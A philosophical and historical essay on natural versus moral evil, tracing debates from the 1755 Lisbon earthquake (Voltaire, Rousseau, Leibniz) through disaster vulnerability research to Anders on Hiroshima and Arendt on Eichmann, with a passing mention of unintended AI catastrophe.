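# Natural evil, moral evil and catastrophes without authors, from Lisbon to Hiroshima and AI

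## The Lisbon earthquake and the two kinds of evil

Natural evil is suffering that no human being is to blame for, such as the deaths in an earthquake. Moral evil is suffering that comes from human wrongdoing, such as a murder. Theologians and philosophers have long used both terms in arguing about why a good God would allow either. Historians of ideas often date the sharp division between them to the years after 1 November 1755, when an earthquake destroyed Lisbon, the capital of Portugal. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy holds that the twentieth century undid this division. He cites Auschwitz, Hiroshima and the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima to argue that people with no wicked purpose can now cause immense harm. A similar worry has since arisen about artificial intelligence (AI), that the work of thousands of people, or a machine's own actions, might lead to a disaster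 nobody intended.

### What happened in Lisbon

The earthquake struck on a Saturday, the feast of All Saints, when much of the city was at church. At about half past nine in the morning, three shocks over about nine minutes brought down thousands of buildings. The fault lay under the Atlantic, two or three hundred kilometres away. Many survivors ran to the open ground by the harbour, where a tsunami hit them within the hour. Meanwhile, candles lit for the feast, household hearths and, by some accounts, looters had set fire to the ruins, which burned for five days. *The Opportunity of a Disaster* (Pereira, 2006), an economic history of the earthquake, lists 87 percent of Lisbon's 40 churches and 86 percent of its 75 convents and monasteries as ruined.

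Estimates of the number of deaths in Lisbon alone run from 10,000 to almost 100,000, because no reliable count of the population existed before the earthquake and the government, afraid of plague, ordered the quick disposal of the corpses, many of which went into the sea. Pereira worked from the lists that parish priests kept of people who went to confession, which show about 148,000 residents before the earthquake and at most about 114,000 afterwards. Some of the missing had only moved away, but the lists also leave out children under seven, and children made up about a fifth of the dead. Pereira estimates 30,000 to 40,000 deaths in Lisbon, and 40,000 to 50,000 for Portugal, Spain and Morocco together. The Moroccan share, perhaps 10,000, is the least certain part of the total, because another earthquake struck there later the same month and the reports mix up the two. *The Lisbon Earthquake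 (1755)*, by the press historian Wilke, gives a wider range of 20,000 to 60,000.

How people died also matters to the question of blame. Earlier studies that Pereira cites estimate that fire killed 2,000 to 3,000 people in Lisbon and the wave about 900. Most of the victims therefore died from the shaking, which in a dense city means falling masonry. In Spain, by contrast, the shaking caused only 61 of the 1,214 reported deaths, and the sea caused nearly all the rest.

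### Why it troubled people who believed in a good God

The news took three weeks to reach Paris and London and a month to reach Berlin, and it stayed in the papers all winter. By Wilke's count, two German newspapers had each printed close to 3,000 lines on earthquakes in Lisbon and elsewhere by the end of March 1756, though a single issue had room for only about 250 lines.

*Un paradis habité par des meurtriers sans méchanceté* (Dupuy, 2011), a lecture given at the University of Tokyo, describes an older Western outlook in which death, illness and accident were God's just punishment of sinners, so that natural evil was a consequence of moral evil. The Jesuit Gabriel Malagrida told the people of Lisbon that they had brought the earthquake on themselves. Protestant pamphleteers in England also saw it as a punishment, but for the Portuguese Inquisition. In France the Jansenists, a strict Catholic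 movement hostile to the Jesuits, blamed a Portuguese king of two centuries earlier for letting the Jesuits in. Each party concluded that God was angry with its own opponents, which is a reason to doubt this kind of explanation. It was also hard to see the deaths as just punishment, because churches had fallen on people at Mass, hundreds of patients had burned to death in the Royal Hospital of All Saints, and small children had died too.

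Augustine, the most influential theologian of the early Western Church, had given another answer. He argued that God did not want moral evil but made human beings free, and a free being can choose wrongly. That may explain a murder, but it doesn't explain an earthquake unless the earthquake is a punishment for somebody's free choice, and then the deaths of children are again hard to explain.

The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz had an answer meant to cover both suffering and sin. He coined the word *theodicy*, from the Greek for "God" and "justice", for an argument that justifies God in the face of evil, and he published a book of that name in 1710. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz on the Problem of Evil* sets out his reasoning. In his view, a perfectly wise and good God knows every world that could exist and creates the best of them, so this world, including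 its evils, must be the best possible one. Everything in a world is connected, so removing one evil would mean choosing a different world that was worse on the whole. "Shadows enhance colors," Leibniz wrote. God wills suffering only for the greater good of the whole, and he permits sin without willing it.

No earthquake could strictly refute this, because Leibniz did not reach his conclusion by adding up the good and bad things he saw. He also had a reply to anyone who tried to, which was that human beings see only a small corner of creation, and happy creatures may live around other suns. But after Lisbon, the argument was very hard to say aloud. Telling a father that his children's deaths improve the universe is perhaps not a contradiction, but few people can bear to hear it or repeat it. Voltaire attacked the doctrine in a poem that went through twenty editions in 1756, and Jean-Jacques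 Rousseau answered him by blaming the people who had built the city. Wilke notes, however, that a number of German writers remained optimists.

### Drawing the line

The American philosopher Susan Neiman has made the strongest case for Lisbon as a turning point. According to the Perpetrator Studies Network's (2020) summary of her book *Evil in Modern Thought*, she argues that the loss of life turned thinkers away from theodicy, and that this shift produced the sharp distinction between natural and moral evil that people now take for granted. One of her main examples is the king's chief minister, later Marquis of Pombal. Asked what to do, he is supposed to have replied that they should bury the dead and feed the living. He also sent every parish in the country a questionnaire that treated the earthquake as a physical event and didn't ask about anyone's sins. It asked how long the shaking lasted,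 whether buildings fell more to one side than the other, and whether the sea rose or fell first.

A 2003 review in The New Republic found the story too neat. Pombal was an official dealing with an emergency and had no theory of evil, and several of the philosophers Neiman discusses died before 1755. *Leibniz's Metaphysical Evil Revisited* (Antognazza, 2014) quotes a sentence from Leibniz's book of 1710 that already separates suffering ("physical evil") from sin ("moral evil"), as well as from the imperfection of created things ("metaphysical evil"). The vocabulary was therefore at least 45 years old when the earthquake struck. Neiman's thesis still holds for the connection between natural and moral evil. Before Lisbon, according to the Australian Book Review's account of her book, people understood natural evils as punishment for moral ones. Afterwards fewer educated Europeans did, and an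 earthquake could be seen as a misfortune with no moral meaning. That change was surely slower than a single date suggests.

The modern distinction between natural and moral evil depends on whether anyone is to blame. If a church vault in Lisbon fell on a woman at Mass that morning and killed her, her death was a natural evil, because nobody had done anything wrong. If a man died in his house because a looter had set fire to it, his death was a moral evil. The amount of suffering does not affect the classification. The physical cause does not settle it either, since some people died in fires set by looters and others in fires started by candles that the shaking had tipped over.

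Human involvement alone doesn't make a disaster a moral evil either. Somebody lit that candle, but lighting a candle on a feast day isn't wrong. Moral evil requires wrongdoing, and people disagree about what counts as wrongdoing. In his Tokyo lecture, Dupuy says that for a culture steeped in Christianity, evil has traditionally existed only where someone intended it. The New Republic's reviewer denies that there was ever such a consensus, even among philosophers. Utilitarians, for example, have always judged conduct by its results. If only intended harm counts as moral evil, then disasters that people cause through carelessness are not moral evils, though they are hardly natural ones. Counting carelessness as wrongdoing would close most of this gap between the two categories.

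### Intending, foreseeing and neglecting

We need to distinguish three ways of bringing about a harm, which a garden bonfire can illustrate. A woman burns a heap of dry leaves. The fire spreads to the shed next door and badly burns the neighbour, who is working inside.

Suppose first that she wants to hurt him. She knows that he is in the shed, and she piles the leaves against its wall. She *intends* the harm, because the fire is meant to hurt him and her plan would fail if he walked away unhurt.

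Now suppose that she only wants to get rid of the leaves. She knows her neighbour is in the shed, feels the wind blowing towards it, and expects the shed to catch fire. She lights the heap anyway because she wants the job done before lunch. She *foresees* the harm without aiming at it. If the wind had dropped and the neighbour had been unharmed, she would have been relieved, and the leaves would still be gone.

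Or suppose she gives no thought to the wind or the shed, although anyone who looked would have seen the danger. She neither aims at the harm nor expects it, but she is *negligent* because she should have expected or prevented it.

The neighbour suffers the same burns in all three cases. Most people would blame the woman whose fire caused them each time, and most severely in the first case. They would excuse her only if she had taken every sensible precaution and a freak gust had carried a spark over the fence. The burns would then be an accident, which is close to natural evil.

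Philosophers have argued longest over the difference between intending harm and foreseeing it. They discuss it under the doctrine of double effect, which is usually traced to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates the doctrine with two bomber pilots, one who bombs civilians to break the enemy's will and another who bombs a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die. Even if both are equally certain to kill the same number of people, defenders of the doctrine condemn the first pilot's act and may permit the second's if the military gain is proportionate to the deaths. On plausible versions, the second pilot must also try to minimise those deaths.

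The doctrine does not clear people of responsibility for a harm just because they foresaw it without intending it. A doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine cannot excuse the patient's death as a side effect. Some critics reject the doctrine because they think the difference between intended and foreseen results never matters morally. Research by Joshua Knobe, which the encyclopedia reports, indicates that people are more likely to say that someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of it. If that is right, a speaker who says "nobody meant this to happen" may be influenced by their opinion of the deed as well as by what people intended.

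A great harm that human activity causes but no one intends might be called a catastrophe without an author. The people who caused it may have foreseen and accepted it, they may have been able to foresee it if they had looked, or they may have had bad luck. How much they are to blame differs greatly between these cases, and knowing that no one intended the harm is not enough to tell which one occurred.

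### Dupuy and his book on tsunamis

Dupuy describes himself, on Stanford University's page *Jean-Pierre Dupuy*, as a French philosopher with a background in mathematics and logic. He made his career at the École Polytechnique in Paris, and for decades he has also taught at Stanford for part of each year. His *Petite métaphysique des tsunamis* appeared in Paris in 2005, shortly after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004. Michigan State University Press published an 81-page English translation, *A Short Treatise on the Metaphysics of Tsunamis*, in 2015, with a postscript on the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011, which also began with a tsunami.

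Dupuy describes two opposite confusions. After the Lisbon earthquake, and again after the tsunami of 2004, people blamed a natural catastrophe on human evil. Human beings planned and carried out Auschwitz and the atomic bombings, yet survivors of the bombs spoke of what had happened to them as if it had been a tsunami. Dupuy takes this comparison seriously. Less than four months after Fukushima, he told an audience in Tokyo that the main theme of his thinking about evil was how it had become independent of the intentions of those who commit it.

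That claim is partly factual, that the people behind these disasters had no wicked purpose, and partly moral, that ordinary ideas of guilt therefore no longer fit what they did. Dupuy could be right about the facts and still be wrong about guilt, because the woman who never checked the wind had no wicked purpose either, and she is to blame for the burns.

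## Rousseau's view: disasters are the work of human beings

In *Existe-t-il encore des catastrophes naturelles ?* ("Are There Still Natural Disasters?", 2005), Dupuy holds Rousseau responsible for the modern habit of blaming natural disasters on human beings. His main evidence is a letter Rousseau wrote to Voltaire nine months after the Lisbon earthquake. Rousseau was answering a poem in which Voltaire insisted that evil was real and that nobody could explain it.

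### Voltaire's poem

Voltaire was living near Geneva when the news arrived. In a letter of 24 November 1755 he compared the victims to a hundred thousand ants crushed on their ant-heaps, and wondered what the preachers would say if the palace of the Inquisition was still standing. His *Poem on the Lisbon Disaster*, finished in January 1756, is subtitled "An Examination of the Axiom 'All Is Well'". The axiom summarized what Leibniz had taught and what the English poet Alexander Pope had put into verse in his *Essay on Man* in the 1730s.

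Voltaire answers believers' explanations of the earthquake. Some called it a punishment. He asks them what sin the infants crushed on their mothers' breasts had committed, and whether Lisbon had been more wicked than London, Paris or Madrid. Others said that the laws of nature made it necessary. Voltaire replies, "God holds the chain: is not himself enchained." A God who made the laws could have made different ones, or could at least have let the fire and sulphur break out under a desert. Others said that the disaster served a wider good, since foreigners would profit from Lisbon's loss. He asks whether the universe would have been worse without the earthquake, and whether these believers could say this to the survivors.

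No other explanation satisfies Voltaire. God may be punishing a guilt that everyone inherits, or carrying out his plans without pity or anger. Matter may have faults that resist him, or this life may be only a trial before the next. Voltaire accepts none of these, and he praises the sceptical philosopher Pierre Bayle for teaching him to doubt. He is sure only that "evil stalks the land, Its secret principle unknown to us". According to Marques (2005), in *The Paths of Providence*, Voltaire first ended the poem by telling mortals to suffer, submit in silence, worship and die. He then put the word "hope" into the last line, and later replaced the lines with a longer passage that ends on hope.

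Voltaire never separates the harm that nature does from the harm that people do in the poem. In one passage a vulture tears its prey, an eagle kills the vulture, a man shoots the eagle, and the man dies on a battlefield, where birds eat him. Voltaire treats war as one more case of living things suffering and dying. He also doesn't consider whether the people of Lisbon could have done anything differently.

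### Rousseau's answer

A friend sent Rousseau a copy of Voltaire's poem. A year earlier Rousseau had sent Voltaire his essay on the origin of inequality, and Voltaire had thanked him for his "new book against the human race". Rousseau's reply to the poem, dated 18 August 1756, begins with a personal complaint. Pope and Leibniz had told him to be patient, because his sufferings were a necessary part of a universe that God had made as good as it could be. This had comforted him, and now Voltaire told him to suffer without hope. Yet Voltaire was rich and famous and had an excellent doctor, while Rousseau, who was poor and incurably ill, still thought that all was well.

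In *Rousseau's Letter to Voltaire Regarding the Poem on the Lisbon Earthquake*, an abridged English version, he then makes the argument that disaster researchers still cite, that it was hardly nature that had gathered "twenty-thousand houses of six or seven stories" in one place. If the inhabitants had lived farther apart and in lighter houses, he argues, the losses would have been much smaller, or perhaps there would have been none. Everyone would have run at the first tremor and been twenty leagues away the next day, as cheerful as if nothing had happened. Instead people stayed among the ruins, because what they had to leave behind was worth more to them than what they could carry. Many died, he says, because they went to fetch their clothes, papers or money.

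Voltaire had wished that the earthquake had struck a desert instead of Lisbon. Rousseau answers that earthquakes surely do strike deserts, but city people never talk about them, and the few inhabitants have no roofs that could fall on them. He asks whether nature must obey our laws, so that we could forbid an earthquake anywhere by building a town there.

Some of this fits what happened in Lisbon. Most of the victims in the city did die from the shaking. Marques mentions that many of the common people's wooden houses survived the earthquake, which supports the advice about lighter houses, though the fires then burned most of them. But by Marques's figures the whole city had twenty thousand buildings, and they can't all have been six or seven storeys high. Running away did not save everyone either, since the tsunami hit the survivors who had run to the harbour. Rousseau offers no evidence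 about how many people went back for their money, and one suspects he had settled on his moral about property before the earthquake. He also suggests that some of the dead had escaped something worse, such as a slow death among doctors, notaries and priests. Marques rightly calls this argument far-fetched.

Rousseau's purpose was to defend God. The full French text, which his editors printed in 1782 among his *Lettres sur divers sujets de philosophie, de morale et politique*, is more careful than the famous lines about the houses. He writes that moral evil can come only from human beings, who are free, and that some physical suffering is unavoidable for any creature that can feel. But he thinks most of our physical ills are our own work, except death, which is hardly an evil apart from the preparations people make for it. He believes God looks after the universe as a whole and does not arrange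 each person's fate, so he has no patience with priests who see divine justice in "purely natural events", or with philosophers who think all is lost when they have toothache.

Voltaire replied on 12 September that philosophy would have to wait because his niece was dangerously ill and he was nursing her while ill himself. According to a note in the same edition, he never wrote to Rousseau again.

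Six years later Rousseau blamed human beings for all evils, not just most of them. In *Emile* (1762), his book on education, a country priest gives a long speech called the *Profession of Faith*, in which he declares, "Man, seek the author of evil no longer. It is yourself." The priest adds that the only evils are those that people do and those that they suffer, and that both come from people themselves.

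An earthquake does not obviously fit that description. But the priest's reasoning is largely about how people experience suffering. He says that a creature without memory or foresight suffers little from pain, and that a man living in primitive simplicity would not feel death coming, while civilised people dread it all their lives. They also ruin their health and then suffer from the remedies. This is a much weaker claim than the one about the houses, because a woman trapped under a beam is in pain whether or not she has ever worried about dying.

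### Whether Lisbon divided natural from moral evil

Neiman argues that the sharp modern distinction between natural and moral evil came out of the Lisbon earthquake, and her argument rests partly on the timing. According to The New Republic's reviewer, the earthquake was such a shock because it struck when educated Europeans had become unusually confident that the world made sense. Science was finding laws everywhere, and people had begun to hope that effort would be rewarded. Since the earthquake, Neiman writes, natural disaster has been "the object of attempts at prediction and control, not of interpretation", and only the evil that people do has still seemed to call for a reason.

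Leibniz's doctrine of the best possible world had already lost most of its defenders when Voltaire attacked it after the Lisbon earthquake. In *Staying Optimistic*, a study of the doctrine's reception through the eighteenth century, the historian of philosophy Lloyd Strickland (2019) calls the belief that the earthquake destroyed it a "commentators' fiction". The doctrine won many followers in Germany in the 1720s and 1730s, helped by the philosopher Christian Wolff, who had endorsed it in a book of 1720, but by the mid-1740s it had lost most of that support. Theologians had objected to it from early on. In 1712 two of them, Knoerr and Budde, argued that the world had been the best possible one only until the Fall of Man, and that Leibniz left Christ with nothing to restore.

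Neiman could accept all this, since a doctrine can lose its followers before a distinction becomes widely accepted. Another essay, Strickland's *How Leibniz would have responded to the Lisbon earthquake*, even gives her some support. Leibniz had separate names for suffering and for sin, but Strickland finds that he never distinguished the pain that natural events cause from the pain that people cause. He explained suffering in general as a punishment for sin or as a preparation for greater happiness, and quoted a Latin tag that means "We are the cause of our evils". Rousseau might have written the same words fifty years later, but with the important difference that he would have been thinking of tall houses rather than sin.

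It's much less clear that the earthquake changed it. Voltaire's poem, written only weeks later, puts vultures alongside battlefields and shows no sign of the new distinction. Neiman also emphasizes the execution of Malagrida, the Jesuit who had preached that the earthquake was punishment for Lisbon's sins. She reads it as a victory for the view that God's purposes have no public function. Marques gives a less philosophical account. Malagrida had condemned people for building shelters when they should have been joining processions, and Pombal, who was trying to rebuild the city, found this intolerable. Some of Malagrida's circle then prophesied a second earthquake on the first anniversary. When the day passed quietly, Pombal ordered the public executioner to burn Malagrida's pamphlet and banished him from Lisbon. Malagrida was executed only in 1761, after an attempt on the king's life had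 given Pombal the chance to destroy the great nobles and the Jesuits together. The charges were treason and heresy, and Pombal's brother presided over the trial. The execution looks more like a minister removing his opponents than a turning point in the history of ideas.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

People who try to predict and control disasters have since come to agree with much of what Rousseau wrote about the houses. They distinguish between the *hazard*, such as an earthquake or a storm, *exposure*, the people and buildings in its way, and *vulnerability*, how easily it harms them. A hazard becomes a disaster only where people are both exposed and vulnerable. Kelman and Golding, in *Unnatural hazards*, call the combination of hazard and vulnerability the "standard mantra" of the field, and argue that vulnerability explains why some hazards end in disaster and others don't.

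In 1976, Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner argued that "natural disaster" was a misnomer. According to *Why "natural" disasters aren't all that natural*, a page on PreventionWeb, a website of the UN's disaster risk office, they traced many disasters to a combination of natural hazards and human vulnerability, and counted development that ignored local dangers among the causes. Another PreventionWeb page, *Stop writing about Natural Disasters*, puts the distinction this way: "A hazard is natural, disasters are not." The United Nations declared the 1990s an International Decade for Natural Disaster Reduction. According to a French association that Dupuy quotes, one of the conclusions when the decade ended in 2000 was that people should no longer speak of natural disasters at all.

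This argument is a little hasty. The disaster requires both an earthquake and a badly built town, so the argument gives no more reason to call the result human than to call it natural. *Disaster vulnerability by demographics?* goes further and treats vulnerability as the fundamental cause. The best defence of that choice is practical, since governments can enforce building codes and do something about poverty, but nobody can stop an earthquake. This is a good reason to study vulnerability and to distrust any phrase that makes deaths sound inevitable. It doesn't show that nature contributes nothing, and everyone would be vulnerable to a large enough asteroid.

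The Indian Ocean tsunami of 26 December 2004 killed more than 200,000 people. The waves reached the nearest coast of Sumatra within about half an hour of the earthquake, which left little time for a warning. They took around two hours to reach Sri Lanka, where tens of thousands died. Two hours is enough to clear a beach, but the Indian Ocean had no tsunami warning system like the one the Pacific had had for decades. Many of the deaths in Sri Lanka therefore had a human cause as well as a natural one.

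Hurricane Katrina, which struck the American Gulf coast on 29 August 2005, supports the researchers' view even more strongly. Much of New Orleans flooded because levees and floodwalls gave way, and many of the people who had stayed in the city were poor and had no car. Dupuy reports that by 2 September a New York Times columnist was calling it a man-made disaster. Opponents of the Iraq war said that the National Guard troops the southern states had sent to Iraq could have greatly reduced the losses at home.

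Marques sees Rousseau's letter as a first step towards the idea of vulnerability and the idea that the state has a duty to prevent disasters. Rousseau scolded the victims for loving their property, whereas modern researchers criticise other people. Sapiens' *Natural Disasters Are Less Natural Than You Think* agrees with Rousseau that buildings kill people in earthquakes, but adds that desperation often drives people to live on land that is certain to flood. A family in a slum on a flood plain has not made the mistake Rousseau describes, and telling them to live somewhere else doesn't help if they can't afford to.

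People can also cause a disaster without being at fault. If the builders of old Lisbon had no good reason to expect such an earthquake, the deaths under their walls were a natural evil, even though people had built the walls. The engineers of New Orleans knew about hurricanes, and protecting the city from floods was their job. If they were negligent, the deaths that followed were a moral evil. People have fewer excuses once they understand a danger, and Pombal's questionnaire about the shaking and the sea was partly a way to gain that understanding.

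### Dupuy's objection

Dupuy does not deny that Katrina exposed poverty and neglect in the United States, but he is troubled by how differently Americans reacted to the hurricane and to the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. They united around their president after the attacks, and many of them turned on him after the hurricane. Societies usually unite against an outside enemy and quarrel over harm they have done to themselves, so Americans seemed to be treating a mass murder as more of an outside event than a hurricane.

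Dupuy's explanation for this is that once Leibniz's theodicy no longer satisfied people, Rousseau put humanity in God's place. Human beings now had to answer for all evil, and since there was nobody else to judge them, they had to justify themselves in their own eyes. Dupuy calls this task *anthropodicy* and thinks it impossible and unreasonable. Evil becomes a problem that somebody should have solved, and nothing can be put down to bad luck.

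Dupuy follows Rousseau's view "right to the bottom". Rousseau had made an exception for death, and Dupuy thinks that some people today would reject even that. One is Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher and a leading figure among the transhumanists, who hope to overcome the limits of the human body by technology. As Dupuy reports it, Bostrom starts from the fact that about 100,000 people die of age-related causes every day. If a sort of roving tsunami, with about half the force of the one in 2004, killed them instead, the world would be horrified and would demand immediate action. Yet people resign themselves to dying of old age, and Bostrom finds the two attitudes inconsistent. Dupuy also quotes the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who regards disease and death at any age as calamities and as problems to solve.

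Dupuy thinks people would lose a good deal by adopting it. Until now they have lived with death by giving it a meaning. A life makes a story partly because it has a beginning and an end, and people struggle to find meaning in something they are only trying to get rid of. He also fears for politics. A free society has to limit itself, and Rousseau wanted citizens to experience their laws as external, like the laws of nature, although they knew they had made them. If people come to think of nature as their own product, they lose the model for any limit that does not depend on their wishes. Sooner or later everything in the world will reflect what someone did or failed to do.

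### Blaming a policy and blaming humanity

Someone who argues that the levees in New Orleans should have been stronger is talking about particular walls, which particular agencies designed and inspected. She need not think that humanity is guilty of the flood, let alone that it could abolish old age and death. PreventionWeb objects to the word "natural" because politicians and aid organisations use it to blame freak events for failures of development. Blaming humanity would also help them avoid responsibility, because if everyone is responsible for a flood, the agency that neglected the wall is no more responsible than the family that drowned behind it.

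Bostrom's comparison does not depend on anthropodicy either. A doctor who wants to cure malaria doesn't think anyone is to blame for it, and one can want to slow ageing without blaming anyone. As Dupuy reports it, the comparison is about whether deaths matter less when people are used to them. One might answer that a tsunami is worse because it kills children, while most people who die of old age have had long lives. That is a disagreement about how bad different deaths are, and neither side has to assume that anyone is to blame for them.

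Dupuy is also a little unfair to Rousseau's letter of 1756. He quotes its statement that most physical ills are people's own work, but comments as though death were the only exception. In the sentence just before the quotation, Rousseau grants that some physical suffering is inevitable. The line from *Emile* suits Dupuy's case better, and so do some of the slogans of disaster prevention. According to PreventionWeb, people cannot prevent many hazards but can prevent disasters. Taken literally, this means that every death in an earthquake is avoidable. People who believe this will look for someone to blame for each death, and will sometimes blame a person who did nothing wrong.

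Dupuy himself has difficulty separating nature from what people do. At the end of the same article, he predicts that future droughts and cyclones will be unexpected products of human action that people will mostly have caused without wanting to or knowing it. If he is right, Rousseau's argument will apply to the storm as well as to the houses in its path. But his reproach that the people of Lisbon cared too much about their money will not fit the many people who helped warm the climate just by heating their homes.

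## Anders and Arendt: immense harm without wicked intent

Dupuy takes the idea that people can do immense harm without a wicked purpose largely from two German philosophers, Günther Anders and Hannah Arendt. They had been students together and were married for some years, and they lived in Berlin between 1929 and 1933, according to Pollmann's *The Second Death*. Both were Jewish and left Germany after the Nazis took power. After the war Anders wrote mostly about Hiroshima, while Arendt wrote about the murder of the European Jews. Both came to think that people with ordinary motives had done much of the killing, but they explained this differently, which leads to different answers about who is to blame.

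### The Promethean gap

Anders gave the name *Promethean gap* to the distance between what people can make or do and what they can imagine or feel. The name refers to Prometheus, who in Greek myth stole fire from the gods and gave it to human beings. Anders set the idea out at length in a 1956 book and more briefly in theses he wrote for students in Berlin in 1959, reprinted in Spanish as *Tesis para la Era Atómica* (Anders, 2019). In the theses, he calls the people of the atomic age inverted utopians because they can't imagine what they produce, whereas ordinary utopians can't produce what they imagine.

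Anders starts from the claim that human feelings keep up poorly with the number of people killed. In his 1957 newspaper article "Commandments in the Atomic Age", later reprinted in *Burning Conscience* (Eatherly and Anders, 1962), he says that a person can at best repent the murder of one man and may be able to imagine ten deaths, but that destroying a hundred thousand people "causes no difficulties whatsoever".

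This matters because feelings can stop people from doing harm. A man who is about to kill someone may picture the body, or the widow, and find that he can't do it. Psychologists call a stimulus *subliminal* when it is too weak to notice. Anders thinks a stimulus can also be too large to cause a reaction, and he calls this kind *supraliminal*. The thought of a hundred thousand deaths does not cause a hundred thousand times as much horror as the thought of one, and may even cause less than the thought of one, so feelings restrain people less as the harm gets bigger.

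At the same time, the act that does the killing has become smaller. Anders starts with ordinary work, where people in a factory or an office do their share of a job without seeing the finished product, and nobody expects them to care what it is for. He believes that Hitler's employees in the extermination camps thought they had only been working. Pressing a button does not even take effort, and it may set off a series of devices that ends in millions of deaths the operator never pictured. The victims are also far away, so the operator sees nothing of what he has done. Ursitti, in *From Genus Mortalium to Mortal Genus*, calls this indirectness "mediality" and finds that for Anders it connects Auschwitz with Hiroshima, because in both cases it took away people's sense of responsibility.

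Much of this is believable. Nobody grieves a hundred times as much for a hundred strangers as for one, and a bombardier sees less of the killing than a soldier with a bayonet. But knowledge can also stop people from doing harm. A health minister who can't picture ten thousand deaths still knows that they are worse than ten, and can act on that. People have also never been able to feel in proportion to very large numbers of deaths. Voltaire, who was among those most troubled by the Lisbon earthquake, compared its victims to crushed ants. The difference by 1945 was how little any one person had to do to kill so many.

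Anders told his readers to try to close the gap by stretching their imagination until it matched what they could do, and above all by becoming more afraid. He rejected the common remark that people already lived in an age of anxiety, because he thought they were not nearly frightened enough. He admitted that the effort would fail again and again, but he thought each failure would be a useful warning against starting anything whose effects were too large for people to fear properly.

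### Victims without hatred

In 1958 Anders went to Japan for an international congress against atomic and hydrogen bombs and talked to survivors in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. *A Paradise Inhabited by Murderers Deprived of Wickedness* (Dupuy, 2021), the English version of Dupuy's Tokyo lecture, quotes the diary Anders kept there. Anders was baffled that the survivors never talked about the culprits or mentioned that human beings had caused the event, and that they seemed to feel no resentment, though he thought they were victims of "the greatest crime". They kept speaking of the bomb as if it had been an earthquake, an asteroid or a tsunami.

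His explanation in the Berlin theses follows from the gap. People hate an enemy they can see. The crew of a bomber at high altitude don't see the people below and have no need to hate them, while the people below, who don't see the crew either, suffer something with no visible cause. Anders thought an atomic war would involve less hatred than any war before it, which he found macabre. In the diary he wrote that just as the world was becoming apocalyptic through human fault, it looked like "a paradise inhabited by murderers without wickedness and victims without hatred".

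Anders did not expect hatred to vanish altogether. He thought governments would still want it for morale and would have to produce it artificially by pointing to scapegoats at home. A country's people might then hate one group while its missiles killed another.

Anders was a foreign guest at a peace congress, and some survivors may have told him less than they felt. In July 1959, a group of young women from Hiroshima whose faces and limbs had been scarred by the bomb wrote to one of the American pilots. They said that they "now" felt no enmity towards him personally, and that he had perhaps acted under orders, or had thought he would help people by ending the war. They knew that men had done this, had considered what those men might have been thinking, and had decided not to hate this one. Their attitude is closer to forgiveness than to the way people regard a tsunami.

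### Claude Eatherly

The pilot was Claude Eatherly, who had flown over Hiroshima ahead of the bomber and signalled it to proceed. By 1959 he was in a veterans' hospital in Waco, Texas. The journalist Robert Jungk wrote in his foreword to *Burning Conscience* that Eatherly had sent money to Hiroshima, forged a cheque, held up cashiers without robbing them, and twice tried to kill himself. The foreword takes Eatherly's side throughout, and another journalist, William Bradford Huie, disputed much of this story in a 1964 book. Anders read about the case in an American magazine and wrote to Eatherly on 3 June 1959.

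Anders told Eatherly that technology had made it newly possible to be "guiltlessly guilty". People could now take part, like screws in a machine, in actions whose effects they couldn't see or imagine, and which they would never have approved of if they could. This had happened to Eatherly first, and it could happen to anyone tomorrow. Anders did not try to comfort him by saying that it hadn't been so bad. He wrote that nobody could repent 200,000 deaths and that Eatherly's attempts were bound to fail, but that they showed his conscience was still working. He explained the petty crimes in the same way. The public was celebrating Eatherly as a hero for something he felt as a terrible guilt, so he committed acts that everyone would recognise as crimes to get the punishment he thought he deserved.

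For contrast, Anders mentioned Joe Stiborik, the radar operator on the plane that dropped the bomb, who had said it was, to him, "just a bigger bomb". He was harsher about Harry Truman, the president who had ordered the attack. As Anders tells it, Truman was asked on his seventy-fifth birthday what he regretted, and could think only of not having married earlier.

Anders's theory is a little hard to reconcile with his blaming Truman. If no human being can feel 200,000 deaths, Truman is not at fault for failing to feel them. Anders must be blaming him for something else, and the letters suggest it is for never having tried.

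The Spectator (1962) found Anders's philosophy better suited to the pulpit than to a school of logic, and "guiltlessly guilty" does look like a contradiction. An example from the English philosopher Bernard Williams helps make some sense of it. A lorry driver who is driving carefully runs over a child who has dashed into the road. He has done nothing wrong, but he will feel something that a bystander does not, because he killed the child, and we would think rather badly of him if he got over it quickly. On this reading, Eatherly's guilt is the burden of having done what he did and does not imply that he is to blame.

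The example of the lorry driver fits Eatherly only in part. By Anders's account, Eatherly learned about the atomic project only after the mission, so he couldn't have foreseen what this particular bomb would do. But unlike the driver, who wasn't taking part in any effort to harm people, he surely knew that he was helping to bomb a city.

In early 1961 Anders took a stronger position in an open letter about the case to the new president, John F. Kennedy. Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, was about to stand trial in Jerusalem and was claiming that he had been only a little cog in the machinery. Anders had lost friends in the gas chambers, and he would not accept this excuse from anyone. "Morally speaking", he wrote, there was no such thing as merely "co-acting", so people must answer for what they do as members of a team as well as for what they do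 alone. He called Eatherly the great "antipode" of Eichmann, because Eichmann used the machine as an excuse for having no conscience, while Eatherly saw that he had become guilty by becoming a cog and refused to be one again.

Eichmann's lawyer, Robert Servatius, argued that his client was no more responsible than the man who released the bomb over Hiroshima. In his letter to Eatherly of 16 May 1961, Anders called the comparison senseless because the airmen had carried out two missions that they were bound to regard as acts of war, while Eichmann had worked for years at exterminating people whose deaths had nothing to do with winning the war. Anders added that Eichmann had sat in the meetings where the organisers discussed how to carry out the killing, and had at times watched it himself.

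These are good reasons for treating the two men differently, but none depends on the Promethean gap. They concern what Eichmann knew, what position he held and how long he continued, all of which a judge in any century could have considered. Anders seems to need the gap to explain how such harm happens, but to return to older ideas when he judges how guilty someone is.

### Arendt and the banality of evil

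Arendt reported on Eichmann's trial in Jerusalem for The New Yorker and published her report as a book, *Eichmann in Jerusalem: A Report on the Banality of Evil*, in 1963. The prosecution presented Eichmann as a monster, but she found the man in the dock much less impressive. He spoke in stock phrases, even about his own death. He complained at length to the Israeli policeman questioning him, a Jewish refugee from Germany, that he had never risen above lieutenant colonel in the SS, and he seemed to expect sympathy. She wrote that he had no motives at all apart from a great eagerness to advance his career.

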